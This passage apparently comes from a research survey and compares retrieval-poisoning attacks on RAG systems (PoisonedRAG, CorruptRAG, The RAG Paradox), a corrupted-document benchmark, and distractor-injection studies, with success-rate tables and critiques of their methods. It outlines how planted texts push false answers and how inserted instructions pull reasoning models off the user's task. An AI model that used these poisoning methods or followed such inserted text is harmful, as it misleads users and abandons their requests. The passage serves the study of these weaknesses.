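| Dataset | Texts in the collection | Success, black-box | Success, white-box | Retrieval F1, black-box | Retrieval F1, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
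| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Without the attack, the system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of these questions correctly.

A large collection offers little protection, because the planted texts only have to outscore the few texts closest to the question. On Natural Questions, the planted texts needed both the question and the false statement to succeed reliably. Planting only the question gave a retrieval F1 of 1.0 but a success rate of 0.03, while planting only the false statement gave a retrieval F1 of 0.48 and a success rate of 0.69. On HotpotQA, the false statement alone succeeded every time, with a retrieval F1 of 0.99, apparently because a statement that answers one of those questions already resembles it enough to be retrieved.

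These success rates measure how far the system relies on what the retriever returns, whereas AddSent's measure misreading. When the retriever returns only the five planted texts, the model has no evidence for the correct answer. A careful person relying on those texts would also give the attacker's answer, so these cases are not valid attacked examples in the sense used for SQuAD.

### Why more access did not always help

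Zou and colleagues write that the white-box attack is more effective than the black-box attack in most cases. But across their eight language models and three datasets, it did better in only 11 of 24 comparisons, worse in 10 and equally well in three.

An attacker who knows the retriever can improve only the first of the two steps, retrieval, which had little room for improvement. On HotpotQA, retrieval F1 was already 1.0 in the black-box setting. On MS-MARCO, white-box access raised it from 0.89 to 0.94, but the success rate with PaLM 2 fell from 0.91 to 0.90.

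The extra optimisation may also weaken the second step. Zou and colleagues suspect that HotFlip's word changes slightly disturb the meaning of the text. They also suggest that repeating the question before the false statement helps lead the language model to the false answer, an advantage that is partly lost in the white-box version. With Llama-2-13B on MS-MARCO, the attack's success rate fell from 0.91 to 0.74 when the attacker knew the retriever.

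Many of the other differences are too small to interpret. With 100 questions, the 5-point difference between 0.99 and 0.94 has a margin of error of about 5 points. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they planted only one PoisonedRAG text per question. The white-box version did worse than the black-box version in nine of 12 comparisons across four OpenAI models and the same three datasets. The retriever returned the planted text for at least 97% of questions in both settings.

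### CorruptRAG and a single planted text

Five planted texts can displace all the genuine ones from the search results, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed CorruptRAG for an attacker who can plant only one text per question, which must compete with four others. They checked 50 searches on Natural Questions and found that most returned fewer than three texts supporting the correct answer.

CorruptRAG is black-box and repeats the question to get its text retrieved, as PoisonedRAG does. The rest of the text presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current. One version, CorruptRAG-AS, fills in a fixed template. The other, CorruptRAG-AK, has a language model rewrite the result as ordinary prose. These are the success rates against GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a model judge and one planted text per question:

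| Dataset | PoisonedRAG, black-box | CorruptRAG-AS | CorruptRAG-AK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| MS-MARCO | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

CorruptRAG's success rates against the four OpenAI models ranged from 0.84 to 0.98. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned the planted text for 99% of questions under PoisonedRAG and 98% under CorruptRAG, so CorruptRAG's entire advantage comes from getting the model to give the attacker's answer once the text is retrieved. Retrieval F1 was 0.33 for both attacks, the highest possible value.

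The comparison slightly favours CorruptRAG because its attacker must know the correct answer, which PoisonedRAG's text does not use. Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker can get this answer by asking the system beforehand, a reasonable assumption for a public service.

They also compared three ways of scoring the attacks on MS-MARCO:

| Scored by | PoisonedRAG, black-box | PoisonedRAG, white-box | CorruptRAG-AS | CorruptRAG-AK |
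|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substring matching | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Model judge | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| People | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

CorruptRAG-AK leads black-box PoisonedRAG by 35 points under substring matching, but the lead is 23 when people judge the answers. Substring matching missed many of PoisonedRAG's successes, presumably because the model worded the false answer differently. In Zou and colleagues' own check on Natural Questions, however, substring matching gave a higher success rate than people did in eight of ten comparisons, by up to 8 points, so no single correction would work for every study.

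Adding genuine evidence weakens PoisonedRAG much more than CorruptRAG-AS. On Natural Questions, Zhang, Chen and colleagues added five texts supporting the correct answer to each question and let the retriever return ten. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.14, while CorruptRAG-AS's fell from 0.97 to 0.80. PoisonedRAG seems to depend heavily on how many texts support each answer. In Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA tests without a defence, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies with one PoisonedRAG text and in 96 with five.

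### An attacker who does not know the questions

PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG prepare their texts for a specific question. *The RAG Paradox* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who knows neither the questions nor the retriever. This attacker sees only which websites the system cites, and can publish on some of them. The paradox is that the citations systems provide to earn trust also show an attacker where to publish.

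The attack is untargeted. It takes existing documents, reverses and mixes up the facts in them, and publishes the results alongside the originals. Choi and colleagues call PoisonedRAG white-box because its attacker knows the questions, so the label again depends on who is classifying:

| Attack | Knows the questions | Knows the retriever | Needs the correct answers | Label given by its developers |
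|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, first version | Yes | No | No | Black-box |
| PoisonedRAG, second version | Yes | Yes | No | White-box |
| CorruptRAG | Yes | No | Yes | Black-box |
| The RAG Paradox | No | No | No | Black-box |

An attacker who doesn't know the questions does much less damage. Choi and colleagues altered a growing share of the documents in two collections and measured the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell by nearly 21% with one retriever, Contriever, but by only 2–4% with the others. On Natural Questions, it fell by about 10% with BM25, a retriever that matches words, and by 2–5% with the rest. These figures measure the fall in accuracy over all questions, so they can't be compared directly with a targeted success rate of 0.97.

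Choi and colleagues also ran a small test on two commercial services, ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. They invented people, published profiles of them, and then published altered versions. Accuracy on questions about these people fell from 100% to 5% for ChatGPT and from 100% to 35% for Perplexity. Accuracy on questions about rare species fell from 100% to 85% for both.

The test shows that such services can retrieve newly planted pages, but the larger falls in accuracy are an extreme case because the researchers wrote both the "correct" profile and the false one. Neither the model nor a careful reader could independently tell which was right. The species are a fairer test. All the accuracies are multiples of 5%, which would fit a set of about 20 questions, so a fall to 85% would mean three wrong answers. Choi and colleagues also count as a successful example a reply that correctly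 noted the sources' disagreement about the shape of a frog's snout. Many users would prefer that reply to a confident answer from either source.

### RAGStress

*RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, October 2026) measures what happens without an attacker, when documents in a collection are wrong for ordinary reasons such as outdated facts or typing errors. The questions come from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Yang and colleagues turned each of 14,042 questions into a short reference document that states the correct option. They then had a language model produce 12 damaged versions of each document, covering four kinds of damage at three levels of severity. The original and damaged documents together make a collection of 182,546.

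They asked five models 700 questions under 15 conditions, or 52,500 questions in total. In most conditions, the retriever could return only documents with one type and level of damage. The metric is exact match on the letter of the chosen option, which avoids the problems of scoring free text. The program takes the first A, B, C or D in the reply, so a reply that opened with a word such as "Based" might count as B. The near-perfect clean scores suggest that this was rare, at least when the documents were sound. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three levels of severity:

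| Documents | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Wrong answer in place of the right one | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Right answer, then a contradiction | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Error in a number | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
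| Off-topic sentences added | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| All types mixed | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

All five models scored within 1.4 points of each other with clean documents, but their scores differed widely when the documents gave the wrong answer. Every model did worse with these wrong documents than with none. Qwen3-32B fell from 100% to 29.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 99.7% to 74.7%.

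Yang and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy without documents does not predict its robustness, because Qwen3-32B is more accurate than Opus 4.6 without documents but much less robust. The evidence is thin, since they tested only five models. Opus 4.6 also scored eight points below the older Sonnet 4 without documents, which is odd. The models ran through different interfaces, so some of the difference may come from how each service handles a prompt without documents.

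The mixed condition looks mild given that about 79% of the retrieved texts were damaged. This is because the damage was often harmless: documents with off-topic sentences or a wrong number still point to the correct option.

Two of the conditions resemble adversarial insertion because they only add sentences. The added contradiction names a different answer as correct, so Jia and Liang would have rejected it as invalid. The off-topic sentences are valid, but unlike AddSent's, they don't imitate the question or offer a fake answer. Neither the small losses in the off-topic row (0.4 to 4.6 points) nor BERT's low score under AddSent shows how well these models would resist AddSent. PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG, The RAG Paradox and RAGStress all use different metrics and different kinds of text, so their scores can't be compared directly with the SQuAD results.

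### Inserted text that competes with the user's task

Inserted text can also give the model another task. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They inserted an unrelated problem into the prompt, such as a competition maths question or a logic puzzle, with an instruction to work on it. The attacker has no access to the model. An attack succeeds if the model completes the original task without the insertion but fails with it.

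These are the accuracies in percent on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU. The third column is an average over four ordinary injected instructions without a hard problem, and the last column gives the range over five kinds of problem:

| Model | No insertion | Ordinary injected instruction | Unrelated problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.0 | 88.9 | 84.9–89.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | Below 1 | Below 1 |
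| Qwen3-4B | 80.3 | 15.3 | 7.9–23.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 1.6 | Below 1 to 12.8 |

According to the abstract, the insertions reduced accuracy by up to 60%, but DeepSeek-R1 lost more than 88 points. Random guessing on four options would score about 25%, so a score below 1% means the model had stopped answering the question rather than misreading it. This is very different from a BiDAF model choosing the wrong name.

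On this dataset, ordinary injected instructions harmed DeepSeek-R1 and Claude about as much as the hard problems did, so the weakness seems to be a general tendency to follow inserted instructions. The hard problems sometimes mattered more on other tasks. For example, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 88.0% to 47.7% with ordinary injections and to 8.1% with a coding problem.

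Zhang, Xu and colleagues also report that the smaller Qwen3-4B was consistently more robust than Qwen3-8B. This holds for all five kinds of problem on MMLU-Redux, but Qwen3-8B scored higher under three of the five on the instruction-following test.

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, studied a similar failure without an attacker. In their test, DistractionIF, a model must translate, edit or otherwise process a text that contains three leftover notes, such as an editor's comment or a formatting hint. The notes look like instructions, but the model should treat them as part of the text. GPT-4o judges each reply on five criteria: whether the model did the task, whether it ignored each of the three notes, and whether the format is right. A reply passes only if it meets all five.

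When Qwen3 models answered without writing out their reasoning, larger models did worse than smaller ones. The pass rate was 65.97% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). Su and colleagues suggest that larger models are more likely to read a stray note as a request from the user.

The strict rule for passing magnifies the difference. If a model met each of the five criteria independently with probability *c*, its pass rate would be c⁵. A pass rate of 65.97% corresponds to a *c* of about 0.92, and 37.6% to about 0.82, so a fall of about ten points on each criterion could produce the 28-point fall in the pass rate. It is also surprising that such a small model completed so many of the tasks properly. Su and colleagues checked 200 of the judge's decisions for each of several models and describe disagreements as rare, but give no error rate.

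Pass rates did not depend on size alone. Asking the models to reason first lowered the pass rate for Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters that use all their parameters on every word, but raised it for the three models that use only some of their parameters at a time, including the largest. Commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro generally did better than the others, though none was fully robust. Training Qwen3-8B further on 2,000 similar examples raised its pass rate from 54.0% to 66.0% when the instruction and the text came in the same message, and from 60.0% to 75.5% when the instruction came from the system prompt.
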